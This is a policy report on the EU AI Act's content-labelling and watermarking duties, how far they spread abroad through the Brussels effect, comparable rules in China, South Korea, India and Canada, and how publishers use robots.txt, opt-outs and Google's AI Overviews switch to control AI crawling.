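The AI Omnibus is the main change to European AI rules since the campaign began, and little of it looks like a concession on content. Visible labels for deepfakes became mandatory on schedule in August 2026. The Commission had proposed giving existing products until February 2027 to start marking their output, but Parliament and the member states moved the deadline up to December 2026. They also added the ban on nudifiers, which affects xAI more than most companies.

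The Omnibus did give companies a long delay on the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The organisations that write technical standards were also late, so companies would have had to follow rules whose details did not yet exist. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a report for the Commission in September 2024, before Trump's re-election.

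There is some evidence that American pressure influenced the EU. A senior EU official told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the Commission had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. The American government and European industry wanted some of the same changes, so nobody can cleanly separate their influence. But American pressure failed when it lacked other support. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the planned code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission still published it three months later.

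American pressure may have affected enforcement more than the text of the rules. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed an antitrust fine on Google for a few days because of worries about tariffs, then imposed it at €2.95 billion. The fine on X came two years after the case opened and was far below the legal maximum. Fear of Trump could explain both the delay and the amount, but the Commission has also been slow in its case against Meta over scam advertisements, and it was investigating X for more serious breaches than the ones it punished.

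## How developers and other governments have responded

While the US government was trying to weaken Europe's digital rules, many Europeans expected the rest of the world to adopt them. The Council said in 2024 that the AI Act "can set a global standard", though Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that it will. If the Council is right, companies and governments can see how a rule works in the EU before they adopt it. Hidden marks in AI-generated pictures have spread far beyond Europe, but European law may not be the main reason.

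### Two kinds of Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford named this kind of influence in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), where she argued that the EU can regulate markets elsewhere without anyone's agreement. In the *de facto* form, companies change a product to satisfy EU law and then sell the same product everywhere. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass similar laws.

The de facto form needs five conditions, according to Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*:

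1. The market is so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
2. The government has institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules.
3. It wants strict rules.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but investors can take their money elsewhere.
5. Companies find it impossible, or not worthwhile, to make different versions for different markets.

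The de jure form depends more on persuasion. Companies that already comply with the European rule may lobby for it at home, so that their competitors have to comply too. Governments may also copy the EU because its laws are detailed, available in many languages and respected by their own voters.

Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes both forms of the Brussels effect from the law's direct reach. An American company that marks pictures for its German users is obeying a law that binds it. The Brussels effect begins when the company also marks pictures for its Brazilian users, which the law does not require.

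### Why some rules travel

A company facing a new European rule has three main options, each with its own cost:

- **One global build.** The company pays for the European change and for the effects of the same change in other markets.
- **A separate European version.** It pays for the European change and for maintaining two versions.
- **A late launch, or none.** It gives up its European profits for a time.

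Suppose an image generator earns €40 million a year in profit in Europe and €200 million elsewhere. A watermark costs €2 million to develop, and running it outside Europe costs another €100,000. Keeping two versions would cost €500,000, so the company watermarks everything. If the rule instead required a visible label that drove away 2% of users, using the label worldwide would cost €4 million a year in lost profits outside Europe, so the company would build a separate European version.

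Developers also have a legal reason to add hidden marks outside Europe. Article 50 can apply to a picture made in Brazil if people in the EU use it, and the developer can't know in advance where a picture will end up. Objection forms and consent screens are much easier to limit to Europe, because a company usually knows where an account holder lives.

### Global builds and European versions

Google introduced its SynthID watermark for images in August 2023, and OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to pictures from DALL-E 3 in February 2024. Both companies acted before the AI Act entered into force, and they did not limit their marks to Europe. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* (2026) collects reports that Adobe, Meta and Stability AI were also using one or both techniques by August 2026. The same reports found neither in pictures from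 Midjourney, which belongs to an industry group that promotes provenance metadata.

Differences between developers' European and American services mostly concern personal data. LinkedIn began training AI on its members' data in September 2024 but left out Europeans until November 2025. Meta offers its objection form to Europeans but not to Americans. Its assistant launched in the EU in March 2025 with only text chat, while Americans could also use it to generate pictures. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* says some American firms responded to earlier digital laws in the same way, by redesigning only their European services.

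### Late launches

Several AI products have reached the EU months after other markets:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy; Ireland's regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy, mainly the dispute over training on public posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
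| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI did not name a specific law |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition law |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | No date given at the announcement | Competition law |

The products that arrived took between two and eighteen months to do so. Some other features that Apple held back in 2024 were still missing in June 2026, according to *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27* (Mitchell, 2026). None of these companies publicly blamed the duty to mark or label AI content.

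Apple has withheld Siri AI from the EU and blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, which requires it to give rival assistants equal access to the iPhone. Apple says this access would expose users' data and that the European Commission rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. According to Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, the Commission's spokesman said that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption and that the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only".

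Whichever account is right, the AI Act is unlikely to be the obstacle. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that Europeans will get the same assistant on Mac computers and Vision headsets. The AI Act's transparency duties apply to an assistant on any device, but the Commission has applied the Digital Markets Act's platform duties to the operating systems of iPhones and iPads and not to those of Macs and headsets. Apple also left China out of the launch, for different reasons, so the EU isn't the only market where regulation delays AI products.

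Licences for open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to interpret. Since September 2024, Meta's licence for Llama models that process images has excluded companies based in the EU. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and its immediate dispute was about privacy. In December 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released a video model whose licence excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea without giving a reason. AI legislation might explain the exclusion of the EU and South Korea, but Britain had no comparable law.

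### How many companies follow the Act voluntarily?

The most widely quoted evidence for a Brussels effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. The foundation found that 47% of the companies that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU, which is 3% of the full sample, and around 34 of those 96 were American.

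Hajdari also first writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that the Act binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 companies probably sell there, so they may be following the Act because they are required to. Citing a law doesn't show that a company has changed its products. In the full sample, only 12.4% of companies had a policy that required a person to review individual AI decisions.

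A better study would compare the same product inside and outside Europe. A researcher could generate a hundred pictures from an account in Berlin and a hundred from one in São Paulo, then check both sets for marks.

### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with Article 50. Most of the available figures are forecasts, and many concern the Act's high-risk rules:

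- **A study for the Commission (2021).** Researchers estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking that it complied would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission paid for the study and was proposing the law.
- **The Center for Data Innovation (2021).** This think tank, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that it had applied the costs of high-risk systems far too widely.
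- **appliedAI (2022).** This German organisation, which helps companies adopt AI, surveyed 113 European startups. Half expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. The survey shows what founders feared, and it took place before legislators had agreed on the final text.

The Commission's later simplification plan proposed that companies no longer have to register certain systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. This would save each company about €100, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026). Sixty civil society groups objected that the change could turn the Act into self-regulation. If the estimate is right, the EU would be giving up a public record to save companies very little money.

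*EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) screened 50 European AI companies in April 2026 and found that 22 had taken no visible steps to meet the duties they would have under Article 50. The screening used only public information and a method from a compliance website, and the duties were due to apply four months later. The result suggests that many smaller companies were unprepared, but it doesn't show whether cost was the reason.

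Small companies are at a disadvantage because much of the cost is fixed. If a watermark and detector cost €200,000 a year to run, that is 20 cents per user for an app with a million users and €20 per user for one with ten thousand. Free tools reduce this cost, and a small developer can build on a model that already marks its output.

### Labelling rules in Asia

China, South Korea and India all began requiring labels or marks before Article 50 applied in August 2026.

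China acted first. Since January 2023, companies there have had to put unobtrusive technical marks in AI-generated content and visible labels on content that could confuse the public. Under more detailed rules that took effect on 1 September 2025, AI services must add metadata that identifies the provider, and people who publish AI content must declare it. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Users can ask for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

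China required providers to add hidden marks to AI-generated content before the EU did, which weakens the claim that Europe leads and others follow. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included notices for chatbots and deepfakes before China published its first draft, but it did not require hidden marks. European legislators added that requirement later, when China's was already in force, though they may not have copied it from China.

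South Korea is a better example of European influence. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble the EU's high-risk rules. Since 22 January 2026, it has required AI companies to tell users when a product or service uses generative AI and to label the output. Much like Article 50, it requires a clearly perceptible notice on deepfakes, with a looser rule for art. The duty falls on companies that offer AI products or services, so a film studio that only uses an AI tool doesn't have to label the result. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

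India's amended rules for online platforms took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic pictures, video or audio must label them prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and check their answers. A platform that knowingly ignores these rules can lose its protection from liability for users' posts. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped this requirement after the industry objected.

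| | Applies since | Visible label | Hidden mark | Text | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025; earlier rules from January 2023 | Content that could confuse people | Yes | Covered | Must read marks and label posts |
| South Korea | January 2026 | Deepfakes; other output may carry a hidden mark and a notice | Allowed as an alternative | Covered | No general duty |
| India | February 2026 | Realistic synthetic media | Yes, where feasible | Not covered | Large ones must ask users and check |
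| EU | August 2026; December 2026 for marks from older systems | Deepfakes and some text | Yes | Covered | No duty under Article 50 |
| Canada | Proposed | Realistic synthetic media | No | Not covered | Must label |

China and India require platforms to tell viewers what information is in the marks on AI-generated content, and California will do so from January 2027. Article 50 of the EU AI Act and South Korea's law impose no such general duty on platforms.

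### Canada looks at everyone else's rules

Canada has no general duty to disclose AI-generated content. The Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would require social media companies to label synthetic recordings that people are likely to mistake for real ones. The Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026) describes these as recordings of "a person, object, place, entity, or event", the same five things listed in the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. The Canadian drafters had evidently read the European text, but they put the duty on platforms, which Article 50 does not cover, and none on the developers of AI systems.

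The government consulted the public on further transparency rules from July to September. Its discussion paper describes the rules in California, the EU, South Korea and China, and notes that there is little evidence so far that these rules help people recognise AI content. It also raises the concern that people may ignore labels or trust unlabelled content.

Canadians disagree about how far AI transparency rules should go. A House of Commons committee wants standardised, visible labels across platforms and broadcasting, according to Narcity's *AI content should be labelled*. The Canadian Bar Association prefers risk-based rules over labels on every use of AI, according to CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026). The law professor Michael Geist argues that Bill C-34 doesn't fully solve the problem of misleading content. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes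 a separate law that would also make companies disclose the works they trained on and how often the authorities demand users' data. Bill C-34 was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

This looks more like what Crum calls *experimentalist governance* than a Brussels effect. Governments unsure what works try different rules, watch one another and copy selectively, and none sets the standard. In August 2025, before most of these labelling rules applied, Crum expected the AI Act to fit this pattern because AI's risks are less certain than those of earlier digital products and because much of the Act prescribes procedures and leaves the details open. His prediction has held up fairly well for governments.

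### Other reasons for the spread of marks

Companies had several reasons to mark AI content that had little to do with Brussels.

Technology and media companies founded the C2PA coalition in February 2021, two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In July 2023 seven American developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House they would develop watermarks or similar tools. The promise was voluntary, but Google introduced SynthID only a month later. Companies also had a technical motive, because marks help them keep their own models' output out of future training data.

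Advertisers probably played a smaller part. They don't want fake endorsements or their brands next to deceptive videos, and the advertising group Publicis has sat on C2PA's steering committee. But these concerns give platforms more reason to remove harmful content than to mark harmless pictures. Liability gives companies reasons both for and against marking, since a mark can help a company show that a fraudulent picture came from someone else's generator but can also prove that it came from the company's own.

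California's law is the strongest rival to the EU's as an explanation for why companies mark AI-generated pictures, because many of the largest developers are based in the state and the law requires much the same hidden marks. It was due to take effect in January 2026, seven months before the EU's, but the legislature moved the date to 2 August to match the European schedule, according to lawyers cited by ComplexDiscovery. The shared date made compliance simpler, but it is now hard to tell which law led a company to start marking its pictures that summer.

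Text offers a better test of whether there is a de facto Brussels effect, because Europe requires marks in it and California does not. OpenAI developed a text watermark years ago but did not release it. Nearly a third of the ChatGPT users it surveyed in 2023 said they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark and its competitors did not. As a signatory of the EU's code, OpenAI has now promised to watermark longer texts. Watermarking Americans' text too would be good evidence of the effect, because the company would be accepting a commercial risk without any American law requiring it to. If it adds the watermark only in Europe, it has decided that European rules aren't worth extending.

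### What Europe has learned from its own rules

The European Parliament voted to amend the AI Act less than 20 months after it entered into force, according to a Fudan University analysis, which describes the changes as lighter procedures combined with new limits on emerging risks. The biggest change was to postpone the high-risk rules, which had not yet applied to anyone. Legislators had evidence that the technical standards were late and that companies were worried, but they had no experience of how the rules worked.

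American pressure may also have played a part. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* points out that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. The ban on nudifiers is a better example of learning, because legislators saw what Grok did and closed a gap in the law, though they were responding to a scandal rather than a planned evaluation.

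The delay also leaves an early forecast untested, because the first rules for high-risk systems will now not apply until December 2027. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected parts of the AI Act to spread in both forms. They thought the de facto form particularly likely at large American companies with high-risk systems, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

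A proper test of the marking duty would have started with a baseline, such as the 38% of image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues found to have adequate watermarking. The usual next step is to compare the change in Europe with the change elsewhere over the same period:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

This method fails if the Brussels effect is real. Suppose companies respond to the law by using one global build, and the share with adequate marks rises from 38% to 80% both in Europe and elsewhere. The formula gives 42 − 42 = 0, although the law caused the whole increase. Researchers would need to compare generators sold in Europe with similar ones that are not, and check separately whether each product treats Europeans differently.

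For four months in the autumn of 2026, the EU required only new generators to mark their output. Researchers could have compared these with older generators, allowing for the fact that newer products tend to have better marking anyway. They could also have recorded what marking cost companies of different sizes, how many marks survived on social networks, and whether viewers became better at recognising fakes without losing trust in genuine pictures. The older generators' grace period has now ended, so researchers can make that comparison only if someone collected the pictures at the time.

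## What the rules do to the open web

Website owners have long let search engines copy their pages because it brought them visitors. AI companies copy the same pages and send far fewer people back. Many owners now ask these companies to keep away their crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically. Others block the crawlers or try to charge the companies for access. Most owners who ask do so in a short text file that crawlers can ignore, but in the EU such a request can have legal force.

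### robots.txt, line by line

Martijn Koster devised the robots.txt file in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out the current standard. The file sits at a fixed address on the website, where crawlers can look for it. Suppose the newspaper in Lyon from the earlier examples publishes this one:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

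User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

1. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the rest of the file does not name. These crawlers may fetch anything except addresses that begin with /drafts/.
2. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI. The single slash closes the whole site to it, because every address begins with a slash.
3. OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search and may fetch everything. This includes the drafts, surely by mistake, because a crawler that finds its own name obeys only the rules under that name. The newspaper has to repeat the line about drafts here. Two rules would then fit a draft's address, and the crawler would follow the longer one.
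4. Google-Extended is not a crawler. Google treats it as an instruction about what it may do with pages its ordinary crawlers have fetched.

If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may fetch everything. If a server error makes the file unreachable, they must treat the whole site as closed. But the rules are only a request to crawlers and, under the standard, "not a form of access authorization". Anyone can also read the file, so this one reveals where the site keeps its drafts.

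### Names instead of purposes

robots.txt has no line that means "search, but not training". It addresses crawlers by name, so an owner can separate the two uses only if the AI company provides a name for each.

OpenAI provides separate crawler names for search and training, although it may use a single crawl for both purposes if the site owner allows both. Google says that blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site's place in its search results. According to Search Engine Journal, however, the setting does not control how pages appear in Google Search, which includes AI Overviews. Perplexity has a separate program that fetches a page when a user asks a question. *AI Crawler bots (Claude, ChatGPT, Google)* (rya-sge, 2025) quotes Perplexity's documentation, which says that this program generally ignores robots.txt because a person requested the page.

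| Name in the file | What a ban should stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training of OpenAI's models | ChatGPT's search |
| OAI-SearchBot | Crawling for ChatGPT's search | Training; perhaps some links in ChatGPT |
| Perplexity-User | Fetching a page for a user's question | Most such fetching |
| Google-Extended | Training and grounding of Gemini apps | AI Overviews in Google Search |
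| Googlebot | Google Search and AI Overviews together | Very little, but the site largely disappears from Google |

AI companies also change their crawlers' names and what each name covers. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes one revision, after which a site that blocks OAI-SearchBot may still appear in ChatGPT's search. A small publisher has to follow these changes at every company, including ones it has never heard of.

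### Signals about use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a vocabulary that describes uses rather than crawlers. In the August draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define only two categories, training and search. The newspaper could write:

`train-ai=n, search=y`

This would refuse permission to train generative models but allow search. But the draft's definition of search excludes summaries, so the line would leave the newspaper's preference about AI summaries "unknown", and the draft doesn't say what a company should do then. The draft therefore doesn't yet resolve the publishers' main complaint. The working group also hasn't reached consensus on the text. It failed to agree on an earlier version in 2025, when the chairs' IETF slides suggested that a deal on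 training was still possible. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that members were still reviewing which uses the signals should cover.

Search Engine World reported in November 2026 that OpenAI planned to support a shared signal that websites can use to tell AI companies not to train on their content. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* writes the signal as `User-agent: __usage_ai-training` and warns that it does not block any crawler.

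Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets website owners set a price for the use of their pages. A line in robots.txt points to a file with the owner's terms, such as a fee for each crawl or for each answer that uses the page. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were early supporters. At the launch, no large AI developer had promised to pay, and nobody was required to accept the terms.

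Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can refuse to deliver a page to a crawler. Since July 2025 it has blocked known AI crawlers on new sites unless the owner allows them. It also began testing *pay per crawl*, in which a crawler that requests a page receives the code 402, "Payment Required", with a price. If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, it gets the page and Cloudflare collects the money. This works only with crawlers that identify themselves accurately, and an owner can't use it on Googlebot without giving up the site's place in Google Search.

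### What an opt-out is worth in law

In the EU, a valid opt-out removes a commercial developer's permission to copy under the text and data mining exception, so further copying needs a licence. In the United States, no statute gives robots.txt this effect, and Judge Stein has held that the file does not legally count as a technical barrier. Contract claims are doubtful too. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed X's lawsuit against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because federal copyright law preempted X's claims. An American site owner is probably better off with a block like Cloudflare's, since bypassing it looks more like bypassing a paywall.

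European copyright owners have to make their opt-out machine-readable, and courts have begun to explain what this means. According to the law firm Garrigues, the Hamburg appeals court held in the LAION case that software must be able to find and apply the opt-out reliably, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is now reviewing that test. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that a publisher had not validly opted out against the defendant, a news monitoring service. The publisher's robots.txt file named several AI crawlers but not the defendant's.

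The Amsterdam ruling is awkward for publishers because they can't name a crawler they don't know about. The safe solution is to block all crawlers with the asterisk and then allow the search engines they want by name. If many publishers did this, the large existing search engines would keep their access, but a new one would need permission from each site.

The European Commission hopes to reduce the uncertainty by listing opt-out methods that developers must respect. It would review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Candidates mentioned in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* include two protocols designed for the European opt-out and signals that C2PA and IPTC metadata can carry. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, from CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, says the consultation evaluated seven protocols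 and revealed strong disagreement.

The Commission has also published its study of the fingerprint-based opt-out register. The study found that the technology could help creators, according to Pinsent Masons. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* stresses that the register would complement the other opt-out signals. That suits rightholders, who could keep the method they prefer, but developers would have one more place to check.

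### How much of the web is closed?

The best-known count is from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. In 2024 it examined robots.txt files and terms of service on 14,000 websites behind three large training collections. In one of them, C4, it found that within a year robots.txt had fully closed off about 5% of all the text and 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

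Developers already have C4, so these percentages describe what a new crawl would miss if it obeyed the restrictions. The difference between 5% and 45% also matters legally, because if European courts accept terms written in ordinary language as machine-readable, many more websites have opted out than their robots.txt files indicate.

A Google document from the company's American antitrust trial in May 2025 gives a higher figure. Honouring publishers' opt-outs had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens from a set of training data. This was only one dataset, so it doesn't mean that half the web has opted out.

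News websites restrict AI more than most. Three counts of their robots.txt files give an idea of the change:

- **End of 2023.** The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers. The share was 79% in the United States and 20% in Poland and Mexico.
- **May 2025.** A study of reputable news sites and misinformation sites found that 60% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023. Only 9% of the misinformation sites did.
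- **Around the turn of 2026.** The marketing company BuzzStream checked about 100 leading British and American news sites. It found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% at least one crawler for retrieval or live search.

The samples differ, so they don't form a single trend, but the national figures suggest that copyright law is not the main reason for blocking. American sites blocked OpenAI most often, although their opt-outs have the least certain legal effect. Poland is a poor test of the European rule because it had not yet written the Copyright Directive into national law. But many publishers started blocking only after OpenAI announced GPTBot's name in August 2023, four years after the EU created the opt-out.

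### Do crawlers obey?

AI bots mostly comply with robots.txt, though they seem to do so less often than before. TollBit, which sells crawlers access to websites, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 13% of their requests to its clients' sites in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits if publishers believe that robots.txt alone is not enough. But independent researchers at Duke University, who studied server logs for 130 self-declared bots over 40 days, also found that bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all.

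Neither method handles disguised crawlers well. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new, unadvertised websites, closed them to all bots, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity described their content in detail. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was using an undeclared crawler that posed as an ordinary browser. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had wrongly attributed another company's traffic to it.

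### How many readers do websites lose?

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the searches of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches and a link inside the summary in only 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15%. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) also reports the 1% figure. Pew observed real behaviour but did not randomly assign who saw a summary. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people may click less after a question anyway because they only want a fact.

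About 18% of the searches produced a summary. If summaries caused the whole difference, clicks on ordinary results would have fallen by

0.18 × (15 − 8) / 15 ≈ 8%

This is close to the median fall of 10% in visits from Google that members of Digital Content Next, an association of American publishers, reported over eight weeks in mid-2025. It is much less than the drop of about a third that the analytics company Chartbeat measured across more than 2,500 news sites in the year to November 2025. Summaries would have had to appear in roughly 70% of searches to cause a fall that large by themselves. They have become more common since March 2025, but changes to Google's rankings and readers' move to video and chatbots probably explain part of the loss.

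Google has said that the total number of clicks it sends to websites is relatively stable, but it has not published the data needed to check this. Even if the total is stable, news sites could be losing many clicks, because the total also includes shops, forums and other sites.

Publishers that opt out by blocking AI crawlers may lose readers instead of winning them back. In a 2025 paper, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman compared changes in traffic at publishers that blocked the crawlers with changes at publishers that did not. Large publishers lost about 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors after blocking. Zhao and Berman can't fully rule out that publishers blocked the crawlers because they already expected to lose readers.

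### Google's choice and the Commission's case

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google in December 2025. At the time, publishers had to admit Google's crawlers or disappear from its search results, as heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google* explains. The Commission is investigating whether Google abuses a dominant position by imposing unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators. It is also examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to their content, putting rival AI developers at a disadvantage, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025).

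Like Penske's antitrust lawsuit in the United States, the case could cover purely factual summaries that copyright law permits.

Britain moved faster, and on 3 June 2026 its competition authority ordered Google to let publishers refuse the use of their pages in AI search without losing their ordinary search ranking. 陳 adds that publishers must also be able to refuse the use of their pages to fine-tune models, and that Google has nine months to comply and must report every six months. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google announced its own opt-out the same day and will offer it worldwide.

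The opt-out is a switch in Search Console, Google's service for website owners. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that sites are included by default and that only some owners had the switch at first. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says the company won't use the setting to rank pages, but that sites that opt out will get no traffic from the AI features.

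Pew's figures show why few publishers may use the switch. Suppose news sites supply all the results for a search, and summaries cause the whole drop in clicks. If every site stays in, 100 searches bring them about nine clicks in total, eight from the ordinary results and one from the summary. If every site left, Google could not write the summary and they would get 15. But a site that leaves alone gives up its share of the one click, while Google writes much the same summary from its competitors' pages. Leaving makes sense only if enough others leave too. The switch therefore hardly improves the publisher's *outside option*, the economists' term Schrepel uses for what each side gets if it walks away.

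The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July, with answers due by 28 August. It asked whether they would use Google's AI search opt-out and why, and what they thought of Google's plan to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. Their answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that publishers that opt out may lose visibility on the part of the page users see first.

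In August a French publishers' trade association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). On 29 October five French publishing and marketing groups complained to the Commission. They have released neither the complaint nor any traffic figures, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). Their traffic data could be valuable because AI Overviews reached France only on 22 July 2026. Researchers could compare French sites before and after that date with sites in countries where the availability of AI Overviews did not change.

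The investigation was still open at the end of October and could end in binding changes to Google's conduct or a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, quoted in *EU opens antitrust investigation into Google's AI practices*, warned that a compulsory opt-out would "freeze search innovation in place" while smaller rivals stayed free to use AI. His objection is somewhat weaker now that Google has decided to offer an opt-out worldwide. A rule that made Google pay for every summary would affect its product much more than an opt-out.

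American law has not given publishers the same choice. In September 2025, the judge who had found that Google monopolised search declined to order the company to offer them an opt-out. Penske's lawsuit is one of the main remaining attempts to get one.

### Who gains and who loses

Licensing is the best-documented effect of the rules. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times at least $20 million a year. Both publishers have large archives and the means to sue. A regional site that charged AI crawlers a tenth of a cent per page would earn $200 a month from 200,000 fetches. Small publishers can so far only hope that paid crawling will bring them more later.

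Licensing also favours large developers, which can afford to sign many contracts. A lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *EU regulators identify gatekeepers AI advantages in data and infrastructure access* fears that partnerships between Google, Meta or OpenAI and selected publishers will shut others out. Such deals exist, but nobody has shown that they have driven a competitor from the market. The "licensing economy" described in the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* is also a forecast.

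The legal rules themselves could plausibly lead to more paywalls, since Szpunar's test and American law on circumvention both protect publishers' locked pages more than their open ones. But newspapers were adding paywalls long before ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have isolated the effect of AI.

Archives have already suffered measurable harm. In January 2026 Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that barred at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, although a single American newspaper chain owned most of them. Some publishers said they feared that AI companies would collect their articles from the archive rather than from their own sites. Future historians may find pages from these sites missing from the archive.

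Researchers in the EU are better protected by law, because no opt-out can override their exception. But a block like Cloudflare's can stop a university's crawler as easily as a company's, and the researcher then has to ask the site's owner for access. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects this has delayed or prevented.

The May 2025 count suggests that developers who obey robots.txt also lose reputable news sites faster than misinformation sites. It is unproven whether this makes models less accurate, since developers can license good sources and filter out bad ones.

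The harm to small languages is also a forecast, but a reasonable one. A developer that loses access to ten English newspapers can find hundreds more. But a handful of publishers produce much of the edited text online in Icelandic or Maltese, and a developer may not think a licence is worth negotiating for so few users. The Data Provenance Initiative's figures can't show whether this is happening, because the collections it studied are almost entirely in English.
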